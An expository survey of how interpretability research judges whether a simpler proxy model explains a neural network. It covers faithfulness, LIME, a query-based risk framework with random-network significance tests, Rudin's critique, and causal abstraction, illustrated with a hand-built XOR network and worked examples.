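# Formal accounts of explanation in interpretability: how a proxy model relates to its target

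## Target models, proxy models and the question of what makes one explain the other

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to establish how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable coefficients, called weights, of which a large model has billions. Developers design a training process that adjusts the weights until the network does well on a set of examples. This process also produces the network's method for solving its task, which nobody planned. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms behind a network's capabilities, and in almost all cases do not.

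This is true even though anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight, compute the output for any input, and change any number partway through a calculation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to the position of a physicist who knows the fundamental particles and forces perfectly and can move each atom at will. They locate the gap in understanding using three levels that David Marr, a theorist of vision, distinguished in 1982 for any system that processes information: what the system computes and why, what algorithm it uses, and how the hardware carries out that algorithm. Researchers know essentially everything about the hardware level, which for a network means matrix multiplications, but they don't know the algorithm.

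Modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, illustrates how large the gap can be. A person would add the numbers and carry, but a small network that learned the task used a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers could inspect the weights all along but, as Sharkey and colleagues recount, understood the strategy only in retrospect.

Researchers rarely reason about a network directly. They study a proxy model, which is a simpler stand-in for the target model they want to explain. One kind of proxy is a local linear approximation, which approximates the target near one input by a weighted sum of that input's features, as in LIME (2016). A circuit is a subgraph of the target's own components and connections that reproduces its behaviour on some task. A high-level algorithm is a short program over meaningful variables that a researcher supposes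 the target carries out internally. A replacement model is a copy of the target in which more readable trained components replace some of the originals. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's production models.

Researchers often study circuits and algorithms together, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) distinguishes two ways they do so. Some find a circuit and then ask what it computes, while others start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for a place where it might run.

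### Explanation and interpretation

A fact about a proxy model is, on its face, only a fact about the proxy. Inferring that the target works the same way requires justification, and formal accounts of explanation in interpretability are attempts to specify what that justification is.

Carl Hempel's 1948 account held that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws. The account soon faced problems, and Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, observes that no later theory of explanation has won universal agreement. In his working definition, an explanation answers a why-question and consists of an explanandum, the thing to be explained, and an explanans, which does the explaining. If a window shattered because someone threw a rock at it, the shattering is the explanandum and the thrown rock is the explanans. Räz proposes that machine learning researchers state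 both each time, because using a trained model to explain one output differs from using a model and its training procedure to explain everything the model does.

When a proxy is the explanans, the explanandum is either a single output of the target or the way the target handles a whole class of problems. An explanation consists of a proxy, or a description of one, together with a claim about how the proxy relates to the target, because without that claim the proxy is just a second model.

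An interpretation is narrower than an explanation. It is a mapping from the parts or states of a model to human-readable meanings, such as "this neuron is active when the first two inputs differ". An explanation may include an interpretation, but someone could label every neuron in a network and still not know whether the labels were true.

Researchers use "interpretation" and "explanation" inconsistently. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a proposal for a common framework for explanation methods, identifies three positions. Some researchers hold that a model with transparent workings thereby explains its outputs. Others hold that an explainable model is always interpretable, but that an interpretable one may not yield valid explanations. A third group treats the words as synonyms. Zhong proposes using "interpretation" for what an analyst does when reading the evidence, and "explanation" for what the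 analyst then gives to someone else. Sharkey and colleagues use "interpretation" for one stage of reverse engineering, in which researchers who have already broken a network into components form hypotheses about what each component does. The usage closest to the definition above is in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026), where an interpretation is a pair of compatible mappings into human-readable terms, one from the model's structure and one from its behaviour.

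### Behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness

A proxy must at least give the same outputs as its target on some stated set of inputs, a property called behavioural faithfulness. *How Far Can Observation Take Us?*, an online post about choosing between rival circuits, calls it observational faithfulness and defines it as agreement on every input in a domain D. A proxy that is perfect on one domain can be poor on a larger one. Faithfulness also depends on what counts as the output. A network that answers yes or no typically computes a number first and answers yes when the number is positive, so a proxy may match every answer while computing quite different numbers. Similarly, two language models can agree on the most probable next word at every position but assign it very different probabilities.

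Mechanistic faithfulness also requires the proxy's intermediate steps to match the target's. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) illustrates the difference with sorting algorithms. Given the list 2, 3, 1, selection sort swaps the smallest number into first place, which gives 1, 3, 2, and then does the same with the remaining numbers, which gives 1, 2, 3. Insertion sort works from the left and moves each number to its proper place among the ones before it. The 3 is already in place after the 2, so the first step leaves the list as 2, 3, 1. The second step moves the 1 to the front, which also gives 1, 2, 3.

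Selection sort and insertion sort produce the same finished list from any starting list, so someone who sees only the finished lists cannot tell them apart. The difference matters if the sort is stopped early. After one step, selection sort is certain to have put the smallest number first, while insertion sort may still have it at the end. Olah's worry about proxies is similar. A proxy can closely match the target's outputs on familiar data while computing them differently, and so its outputs may differ from the target's on unfamiliar data.

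Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the stronger property explanatory faithfulness and define it layer by layer, where a layer is one stage of a network's computation. An explanation E is faithful to a model M over a distribution D of inputs to the extent that, at each layer i, the intermediate values sᵢ that E gives closely match the values xᵢ that M produces. Faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree and depends on D.

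The definition also makes the strong assumption that the explanation has a stage for every layer. Gauderis and colleagues adopt it but point out that a computation spread over several layers can often fit into one, and a computation in one layer can often be spread over several, so the boundaries between layers need not fall between steps that mean anything to a person. A useful proxy will tend to have fewer intermediate values than its target, and different ones, so we have to define a translation between the two sets of values before we can check whether they match.

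### Layers, causal graphs and interventions

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The results are the layer's activations, and the unit that produces each one is a neuron. The function is often ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. Olah combines two such neurons to compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x = −3, this gives ReLU(−3) + ReLU(3) = 0 + 3 = 3.

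In many networks, including those behind current language models, each layer adds its output to the numbers it receives instead of replacing them. The running total passed from the first layer to the last is called the residual stream. Anything an early layer adds to it is available to all later layers.

One can draw a computation as a causal graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it directly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of the field, treats a network together with a distribution of inputs as a causal model of this kind, with the activations as its variables. One can then ask what the network would output if someone set an activation to a given value.

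In an intervention, the researcher sets an internal variable to a chosen value and runs the rest of the computation. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* gives the example of an algorithm that adds three numbers. It adds the first two into an intermediate sum, S1, and then adds the third. On the input 1, 3, 5, S1 is 4 and the output is 9. If the researcher sets S1 to 9 and leaves the third number alone, the output becomes 14. This is an interchange intervention because 9 is the value S1 takes on another input, 4, 5, 6. An algorithm that added all three numbers in one step would give the same sums but have no S1 to set.

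### A network small enough to check by hand

With most networks nobody knows the true mechanism, so nobody can say for certain whether a proxy has captured it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, avoids the difficulty with a hand-built network. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR, "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of its two arguments is true. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. Layer 0 has four neurons:

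e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Layer 1 has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The residual stream stores each of the nine values in its own direction, so layer 1 can read e, f, g and h without interference from the inputs.

When a = +1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = +1, the first pair is e = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and f = ReLU(−1 − 1 − 1) = 0, and the second pair is g = ReLU(−1 − 1 − 1) = 0 and h = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. Layer 1 then gives i = ReLU(1 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1) = 1, which means true. If d is −1 instead, c and d agree, so g and h are both 0 and i = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0.

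The neuron e is 1 when a is true and b is false, f is 1 when a is false and b is true, and both are 0 when a and b agree. The sum e + f is therefore 1 exactly when a XOR b is true, and likewise g + h is 1 exactly when c XOR d is true.

| Inputs | Number of such inputs | e + f | g + h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a ≠ b and c ≠ d | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a ≠ b and c = d | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a = b and c ≠ d | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
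| a = b and c = d | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One proxy is a two-step algorithm that computes p = a XOR b and q = c XOR d, then returns p AND q. Another is a lookup table that returns true for four inputs, (+1, −1, +1, −1), (+1, −1, −1, +1), (−1, +1, +1, −1) and (−1, +1, −1, +1), and false for the other twelve. The table is a realistic proxy, since a single layer of four neurons can implement it, with one neuron per listed input. The neuron for the first input, ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), is 1 on that input and 0 on the other fifteen. A cross-layer transcoder, which is a trained replacement for a network's layers, can learn a similar table when researchers fit it to the example network.

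Both proxies agree with the target on all sixteen inputs, so both are fully behaviourally faithful. If positive numbers count as true and negative ones as false, other inputs cannot distinguish the proxies either, because the two-step algorithm and the table compute the same function. For example, when a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the target gives e = 2 and hence i = 1, although c and d agree. Both proxies answer false, so both are wrong about the target.

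What separates them is the middle of the computation. To compare the two-step algorithm with the network there, one needs a translation from activations to the algorithm's variables, an alignment map: p is true when e + f = 1, and q is true when g + h = 1. There are then two routes from the activations of layer 0 to a final truth value. One can run layer 1 and translate the result, or translate first and then apply AND. On the input worked above, the activations (e, f, g, h) are (1, 0, 0, 1). Running layer 1 gives i = 1, which translates to true. Translating first gives p = true and q = true, and AND again gives true. If L is the target's step, A the proxy's step and τ the translation at each stage, the requirement is

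τ(L(x)) = A(τ(x))

for every state x in question. A picture of mappings in which every route between the same two points gives the same result is a commuting diagram. The one for the two-step algorithm commutes on all sixteen inputs.

The table's diagram also commutes, but it has corners only for the inputs and the output, so its commuting merely restates behavioural faithfulness. A diagram with more intermediate points is a stricter test. An intervention shows the same difference between the algorithm and the table. Setting h to 0 on the worked input changes the target's output from 1 to 0. The two-step algorithm predicts this because g is also 0, so the change amounts to setting q to false. The table has no intermediate variable on which to make a matching intervention.

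There are two reasons to hesitate before concluding that the two-step algorithm explains the network and the table does not. First, someone who only wants to know what the network will output on the sixteen inputs gets everything from the table and gains nothing from p and q. Second, the two-step algorithm is incomplete, because it merges e with f and so does not preserve which of a and b was true. A proxy with four intermediate variables would be more faithful still, but continuing to add detail would eventually make the proxy a copy of the target, with every weight in place, which brings back the original puzzle. A proxy is meant to leave out some detail, so a theory of explanation has to specify which omissions are acceptable.

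Researchers have given four kinds of answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends the pragmatic view that a proxy (which it calls a "surrogate model") explains its target if it correctly answers the user's questions about the target. On this view, the table is enough for a user who asks only about outputs. The theory of causal abstraction requires the proxy and target to agree when someone intervenes on both, which can be tested for the table only at its inputs and output. Gauderis and colleagues look for a mapping from the target's parts to described parts, and prefer the briefest faithful one. Others count anything that shortens a proof or an estimate of the target's performance as an explanation. For example, someone who knows that the network treats its two pairs of inputs separately can check four cases for each pair instead of all sixteen combinations.

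## The view that a proxy explains by answering its user's questions about the target

On the pragmatic view, whether the lookup table explains the hand-built XOR network depends only on how well it answers its user's questions. A user who asks what happens when a researcher sets neuron h to zero needs another proxy.

One argument for this view is that every proxy omits something, and whether an omission matters depends on what someone wants to know. A standard of explanation that doesn't take the user's questions into account therefore has no obvious way to separate harmless omissions from harmful ones. The view also makes explanations testable, since anyone with access to the target can compare its behaviour with the proxy's answers. A pragmatist's standard can also be as demanding as any other, because a user who cares about internal workings can ask many questions like "What would the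 network output if h were zero?", which are as legitimate as questions about ordinary inputs.

### LIME: a simple proxy for a single prediction

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is an early method that fits this view. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it for people who have to decide whether to trust a prediction, such as a doctor whose software diagnoses flu. The doctor sees a short list of weighted symptoms, in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it, and can compare the list with her medical knowledge.

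LIME needs only the target's outputs. Its proxy works on a list of ones and zeros that records which features of the input are present, because the target's own input format may mean nothing to a person. For text the features are words, and for images they are patches of similar pixels. Given a target f and an input x, LIME looks for the proxy

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

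that is, the g that makes the bracketed total as small as possible. G is the class of admissible proxies, for which Ribeiro and colleagues used weighted sums of features. L is the misfit between proxy and target near x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

To estimate the misfit, LIME makes altered copies of x by deleting features at random, and runs the target on each copy. If z is a copy and z′ is its list of ones and zeros, then

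L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−d(x, z)² / σ²)

where d is a distance and σ controls how quickly the weight πₓ falls as copies get further from x. An error on a copy close to the original therefore costs more than the same error on a distant one. The penalty Ω is zero for a proxy that uses at most K features and infinite for any other, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that K could be as large as the user can handle.

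Take a spam filter and a message with two words of interest, "free" and "prize". The filter outputs 1 (spam) when both words are present and 0 otherwise. Suppose that each deleted word halves a copy's weight, which the formula gives if d² is the number of deleted words and σ² = 1/ln 2. Suppose also that each possible copy appears once in the sample. With K = 2, LIME chooses a weight w₁ for "free" and w₂ for "prize" to minimise

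(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + ½(0 − w₁)² + ½(0 − w₂)²

The copy with neither word adds nothing, because the filter and the proxy both give it 0. The minimum is at w₁ = w₂ = 0.4. With K = 1, only one word can have a weight, and the best weight is 2/3.

| Words present | Filter's output | Weight of copy | Proxy with K = 2 | Proxy with K = 1, using "free" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free, prize | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
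| free | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| prize | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted misfit | | | 0.20 | 0.33 |

A user learns correctly from the two-word proxy that both words push the message towards spam and that they matter equally. But the proxy is wrong about the effect of deleting "prize", which lowers the filter's output to 0 and the proxy's only to 0.4. No weighted sum can get all four copies right, because the words count only in combination and a weighted sum has no term for combinations. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear proxy where a target is highly non-linear even close to the input, but they point out that LIME can estimate the misfit and show it to the user. The choice of features also limits what a proxy can explain. If an image classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of present and absent patches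 will explain why.

A rough proxy can still answer the question that matters to its user. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Someone deciding whether to deploy the classifier needed to know that it relied on a chance pattern in the data set, which the accuracy figure did not show.

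### Queries, candidates and a measure of error

LIME is built to answer one kind of question, which is what the target outputs when someone deletes features from one input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* instead has researchers declare the questions. It defines an interpretability task as a distribution μ over causal queries, a class ℰ of admissible proxies, and a discrepancy measure D.

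A causal query is any well-defined quantity about the target on a stated distribution of inputs. It can concern the target's ordinary running or its behaviour under intervention. The distribution μ fixes how much each query counts, ℰ fixes the form an explanation may take, and D measures how far a proxy's answer is from the true one. Write C for the target together with its input distribution, q(C) for the true answer to a query q, and Sₑ(q) for the answer that a proxy e gives. The risk of the proxy is its expected error:

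risk(e) = average of D(q(C), Sₑ(q)) over queries q drawn from μ

The best explanation is the proxy in ℰ with the lowest risk. The spam example fits this form. Each query is a request for the filter's output on one of the four copies, and the queries have probabilities 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9, in proportion to the copies' weights. The admissible proxies are weighted sums with at most K terms, and the discrepancy is the squared difference.

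In practice nobody can compute the risk exactly, because a researcher can try only some of the queries and must estimate the answers from a limited sample of inputs. An interpretability method is therefore an estimator, in the statistician's sense of a rule that turns data into a guess at an unknown quantity. The guess can go wrong in four ways that call for different remedies:

- Estimation error: another random sample of copies would have given different weights.
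- Misspecification: even the best proxy in the class fits badly, like the two-word proxy with its misfit of 0.20.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible proxies fit equally well. With K = 1, a proxy that uses only "prize" does exactly as well as one that uses only "free".
- Mismatch: the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about, as when a researcher shows that a concept can be read off a network's activations and concludes that the network computes it.

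A task is identifiable if exactly one proxy in ℰ has the lowest risk, apart from differences the researcher has agreed in advance to ignore. Identifiability depends on both the task and the target, so collecting more data on the same queries cannot make an unidentifiable task identifiable.

In circuit discovery, ℰ is the set of subgraphs of the network. A candidate circuit's answer is its output after the researcher ablates everything outside it, for instance by setting those components to zero. D is typically the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between this output and the intact network's.

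*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyzes a network with one input X, which is 0 or 1, and two internal nodes, A and B, that each copy X. The output is 1 if A or B is 1. The four candidate circuits contain neither node, A alone, B alone, or both. Ablating either node alone leaves a circuit that still outputs X, so every candidate except the one with neither node has zero risk. Preferring the smallest of these leaves a tie between A alone and B alone. No reasonable preference can break the tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

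Adding queries breaks the tie. Suppose the queries also include what the network outputs when a researcher sets A or B to a chosen value. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B still predicts 0. The circuit that contains only A likewise fails when the researcher sets B to 1, so only the circuit with both nodes answers every query correctly. In general, if some proxy in the class is perfect, adding queries can shrink the set of perfect proxies but not enlarge it, so removing queries can't make an unidentifiable task identifiable.

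The example is a case of overdetermination, where several mechanisms are each sufficient for the same behaviour, and the main remedy is richer interventions. With methods that only fit observed data, the problem is more often underspecification, where many models fit the data equally well, and the main remedy is to restrict the class of proxies. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions would separate the redundant pathways. Until they do, they should report the whole set of proxies that fit ("either pathway suffices") rather than only the one the method happened to return.

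With this formulation, pragmatists can respond to the charge that their view makes explanation subjective. Researchers are free to choose μ, ℰ and D, but once they have chosen, the target determines which proxy is best. They could still pick a task that favours the explanation they like, and the only proposed safeguard is that they must disclose their choice. People who believe that a network implements one true algorithm can also use the framework, because they too need evidence that singles out that algorithm.

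### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

The paper takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and applied the standard analysis of the time. The analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content of the pictures. It tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

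The equivalent in interpretability is to run a method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and see whether it still returns an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three experiments of this kind with probes, which are simple models trained to read some property off a network's activations. In the first, the probes used the activations of BERT, a language model, to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative. They beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer. But when the same probes were trained on 100 randomly re-initialised copies of BERT, the trained model's results were not statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies at any layer.

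This shows that beating random guessing is poor evidence that the network computed anything, because the words of a review already carry a lot of information about its tone, and much of that survives a pass through random layers. BERT may still represent sentiment. In the second experiment, on parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained model beat the random copies. The third used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, and the trained model did better than the random copies. Its initial word representations already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the final layers the gap was well beyond chance.

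For other methods, the paper relies on earlier studies. In some, image-attribution maps still looked plausible after researchers had randomised the weights. In others, sparse autoencoders (trained networks that split activations into more readable features), circuit discovery and causal abstraction all produced explanations of random networks. The paper's own experiments cover only probes and simple correlations, so they don't measure how often circuit claims about trained models are false.

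The remedy it proposes is a significance test against random networks. A researcher applies the method to the trained network and to B randomised ones, scores each explanation for fit, and computes

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 7 of 100 randomised networks score at least as high as the trained one, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty randomised networks can be enough to reach the threshold, since the smallest possible p is then 1/21. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers, rotate the activations at random, shuffle the labels, or use a partly trained copy. Each tests a different rival hypothesis.

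The paper calls this test a low bar. A method can pass it and still return one of many incompatible explanations, as circuit discovery would in the network with nodes A and B. The paper therefore also asks researchers to state the task, report the remaining risk and the uncertainty, and say which alternatives they have not ruled out.

### What the recipient gains

The query framework does not cover whether a person can use the proxy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* excludes usability studies from its scope because they are about what people understand rather than how well the proxy matches the target. A proxy could therefore have zero risk and still be too complicated for anyone to follow.

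Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018), in *TIP*, put the recipient at the centre. Their terminology invites confusion. What they call the "target model" is the recipient of the explanation, and the system that needs explaining is the "complex model". The recipient may be a person or a simple model such as a short decision tree. A procedure is δ-interpretable if it passes information to the recipient such that

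recipient's error afterwards ≤ δ × recipient's error before

on some stated task. A recipient whose error falls from 20% to 15% gives δ = 0.75. Smaller values are better, and a value above 1 means that the lesson did harm. Dhurandhar and colleagues compare the procedure to a teacher whom a parent judges by testing the child before and after a lesson.

The recipient must stay the same kind of thing throughout, so the information has to come in a form it can use. In one of their examples, the complex model predicts medical costs from 264 groups of diagnoses, and the recipient is a weighted sum over 32 broader groups. Information about how two diagnoses interact is useless to this recipient, because a weighted sum can't represent interactions. In another case they report, the recipient was a semiconductor engineer who used a list of rules to improve the yield of his manufacturing process.

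However, the definition does not require the information to be true of the complex model, which is a large gap in an account of how a proxy relates to its target. Dhurandhar and colleagues allow procedures that use no complex model, so advice from a well-informed coworker would count. The engineer's better yield shows that the rules were useful for making wafers. Showing that a recipient has learned about a particular network would require a task about that network, such as predicting its outputs on new inputs.

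Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, define an explanation of a model as a representation of it in some language, for some audience and purpose. A model is explainable if it has a representation that the audience can understand and that achieves the purpose, and accuracy is a separate condition that the representation must also meet. They split an explanation into a hypothesis and the evidence for it, so that each can suit different people. For example, a patient can understand the hypothesis that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by slowing the heart, and a pharmacologist can check the trials that support it. On this definition, a list of LIME weights is at most evidence, because it does not by itself state what any part of the model does.

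Their standard for completeness is strict, since an explanation must cover every node of the model and how the parts combine. Someone who knows that one part computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure may still not know whether the model adds or multiplies the two. Their standard for verifiability is lenient, since a claim counts as verifiable if there is a method of checking it that the intended audience accepts as adequate, and audiences sometimes accept poor methods.

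A formal criterion can also be too easy to meet. Wolf, Galanti and Hazan (2019), in *A Formal Approach to Explainability*, treat an explanation as a function of the input and the model's output, and call it valid if someone could recover the output from it. They prove that a valid explanation is also complete, meaning roughly that anything in the input unrelated to the explanation doesn't help predict the output. But an explanation that merely repeats the output is valid by this definition. Wolf and colleagues hope people will be able to understand the explanations, but say this can't be formalised.

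### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that proxies of this kind should not be called explanations. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes. A proxy that matched its target perfectly could replace it, and any other proxy misrepresents the target somewhere. If a proxy agrees with its target 90% of the time, a user who can't tell when the two disagree can't rely on the proxy for any particular case.

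A pragmatist can reply that people rely on imperfect sources all the time, provided they know the error rate on the questions they ask. This is a fair reply for an engineer debugging a system over thousands of cases, but a weaker one for a judge with one defendant, because a low average error is compatible with a large error in that defendant's case.

A more important problem, according to Rudin, is that a proxy can use different features from its target even when it matches the target's predictions almost perfectly. COMPAS, for example, is a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the available data, so a proxy that predicts COMPAS scores from race could match them fairly well even if COMPAS never uses race. According to Rudin, the news organisation ProPublica overlooked this when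 it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin thinks COMPAS is probably not linear, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. She proposes calling such proxies "summaries of predictions".

The query framework can describe this error as a mismatch between two queries. ProPublica's model answered which scores go with which defendants, whereas the accusation concerned what would happen to a defendant's score if only race changed. A proxy can be right about the first query and wrong about the second. So the pragmatic view still holds in this example, but only for users who state their question precisely and test the proxy on it.

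Rudin advises using a model that people can read in the first place. She reports that three rules about age, sex and the number of past offences predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Her claim that simple models usually do as well mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as criminal records. Nobody has a comparably short substitute for a large language model, so researchers who want to understand one have to work with imperfect proxies.

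### Idealisation, and where the analogy with science fails

Scientists also explain things with models they know to be false. The standard explanation of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, assumes that molecules are infinitely small and never collide. Páez reviews how philosophers have defended this practice in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*. Catherine Elgin calls such models "felicitous falsehoods" and holds that they need only be true enough for the context. Michael Strevens argues that an idealisation leaves out or distorts only factors that make no difference to what the scientist wants to explain. Others disagree, including Jonathan Kvanvig, who thinks idealised models give understanding only in an honorary sense.

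If Elgin or Strevens is right, a proxy can be wrong in some respects and still explain its target. But this defence does not help with the COMPAS example. The ideal gas model omits collisions because they make no difference to the gas law, whereas a proxy that predicts scores from race may include, as the decisive factor, something that makes no difference to the target.

Páez is sympathetic to Elgin but thinks the comparison with science fails. He considers what he calls toy surrogate models, which are rule lists and small decision trees that give a lay user an overall picture of an opaque system. In science, a toy model and a full-scale model represent the same thing in the world, such as a gas, whereas a toy surrogate represents another model, which typically tracks useful correlations rather than causes.

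He then argues that toy surrogates fit neither of the usual kinds of idealisation. Galilean idealisations simplify a problem that scientists can't yet solve, and scientists expect to put the detail back as mathematics and computers improve. Nobody will put the detail back into a toy surrogate, because that would recreate the opaque model. Aristotelian idealisations keep only a phenomenon's true causes. But the procedures that produce toy surrogates can return many equally accurate ones that use different features (the Rashomon effect), and those features can't all be the true causes.

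Páez concludes that a toy surrogate's value depends on a relation among the proxy, its target and its user, not just on its resemblance to the target. On his account, a good proxy is a tool that helps its user work with the target and reason about what it would do in other circumstances. He requires that the proxy approximate the target's performance reasonably well and that user studies show its intended users understand it. Researchers often skip the user studies. In a survey he cites, only 36 of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations included one.

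His inference from the Rashomon effect is questionable. He holds that many surrogates are possible because there is no known ground truth to check them against, but the target itself is a ground truth that researchers can examine at will. They can change one feature, hold the others fixed and record what happens to the output. The fact that many proxies fit the outputs equally well may show only that fitting outputs is a weak test of a proxy.

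The difference matters in Páez's main example, a decision tree that other researchers extracted from an opaque model of diabetes risk. He suggests that patients could use the tree to see which changes in their habits would lower their risk rating, and mentions cholesterol and smoking. He also accepts that a toy surrogate need not use the same features as its target. Suppose the tree splits on cholesterol only because high cholesterol tends to go with a prescription that the opaque model relies on. If a patient lowers her cholesterol but keeps the prescription, her rating will not change, however well the tree matched the model's past outputs. To be useful to her, the tree has to correctly predict what the model would do if only her cholesterol changed.

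## The view that a proxy explains when interventions on it and on the target agree

A patient who asks how lowering only her cholesterol would change her risk rating is asking about an intervention. On the pragmatic view, a proxy has to predict the effect of such an intervention correctly only if its user asks about it. The theory of causal abstraction requires correct predictions whether or not the user asks, and it also requires them for interventions on the target's internal variables. On this theory, a proxy explains its target if setting a variable in the proxy has the same effects as making the corresponding change inside the target.

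### Translating states and interventions

The theory represents both target and proxy as deterministic causal models, which consist of variables and mechanisms. Each mechanism is a function that computes one variable from others. In the hand-built XOR network, for instance, the mechanism of neuron e is ReLU(a − b − 1). The proxy is again the two-step algorithm, which computes P = a XOR b and Q = c XOR d and returns P AND Q. Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a constant.

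Relating the two models takes two translations. One is the alignment map τ, under which P is true when e + f = 1 and Q is true when g + h = 1. The other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For example, setting e and f to 0 becomes setting P to false. Write L(x; u) for the complete list of values in the network when it runs on input x under intervention u, and A for the same thing in the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

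τ(L(x; u)) = A(τ(x); ω(u))

for every input x and every intervention u that ω translates. On the left, one intervenes on the network and then translates the result. On the right, one translates first and then intervenes on the algorithm.

On the input a = +1, b = −1, c = −1, d = +1, (e, f, g, h) is (1, 0, 0, 1). Setting e and f to 0 gives i = ReLU(0 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1) = 0 in the network, and the resulting state translates to P false, Q true, output false. In the proxy, P and Q both start out true, and the corresponding intervention makes P false. The output is then false AND true, which is false, so the two results agree.

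When u changes nothing, the equation requires P and Q to have the right values in an ordinary run, so the condition includes mechanistic faithfulness. The other interventions test whether later steps use those values as the algorithm specifies. A network could compute P in a neuron that no later step uses, and observing ordinary runs would not reveal this.

### Where the definition came from

The condition comes from general work on causal models. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) asked when two models of the same system, at different levels of detail, agree about the effects of interventions. Their example of a failure is total cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease. Some diet studies found that raising it increased disease, and others found the opposite. Rubenstein and colleagues cite the medical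 consensus that one component, LDL, is harmful and another, HDL, is protective, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects, depending on which component they raise. Setting total cholesterol to a given level therefore has no definite effect on heart disease, and a model with total cholesterol as its only cholesterol variable can't be consistent with the more detailed one.

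Rubenstein and colleagues call the simpler model an exact transformation of the detailed one if the two routes always lead to the same result. Their models have random inputs, so the result is a probability distribution. They also require that every permitted intervention on the simpler model correspond to at least one on the detailed model, and that ω preserve order. This means that adding a further change to an intervention never undoes part of its translation.

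Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, objected that this relation can hold between unrelated models. If a researcher considers only one input and permits no interventions, the condition compares a single state of each model, so two unrelated models count as exact transformations of each other. The researcher can also choose freely which interventions ω pairs. Suppose X₂ is a copy of X₁ in one model and independent of X₁ in another. If ω pairs "set X₁ to 0" in the first model with "set both to 0" in the second, and does the same for 1, the paired interventions have identical results, although only the first model has a causal link between the variables.

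They fixed this by deriving ω from τ, so that nobody can choose it for convenience, and by requiring every high-level state to correspond to some low-level state. The strictest relation they define, constructive abstraction, divides the low-level variables into one cluster for each high-level variable, plus a remainder that the high-level model ignores. Each high-level variable gets its value from its own cluster alone, and every possible high-level intervention must have a low-level counterpart. One of their examples has 99 voters in three groups, with each group's total vote as a high-level variable. Fixing one voter's ballot has no high-level counterpart, because it does not determine the group's total. Neuron e is like the single voter, because when e is 0, whether P is true still depends on f. An intervention on P has to set e and f together.

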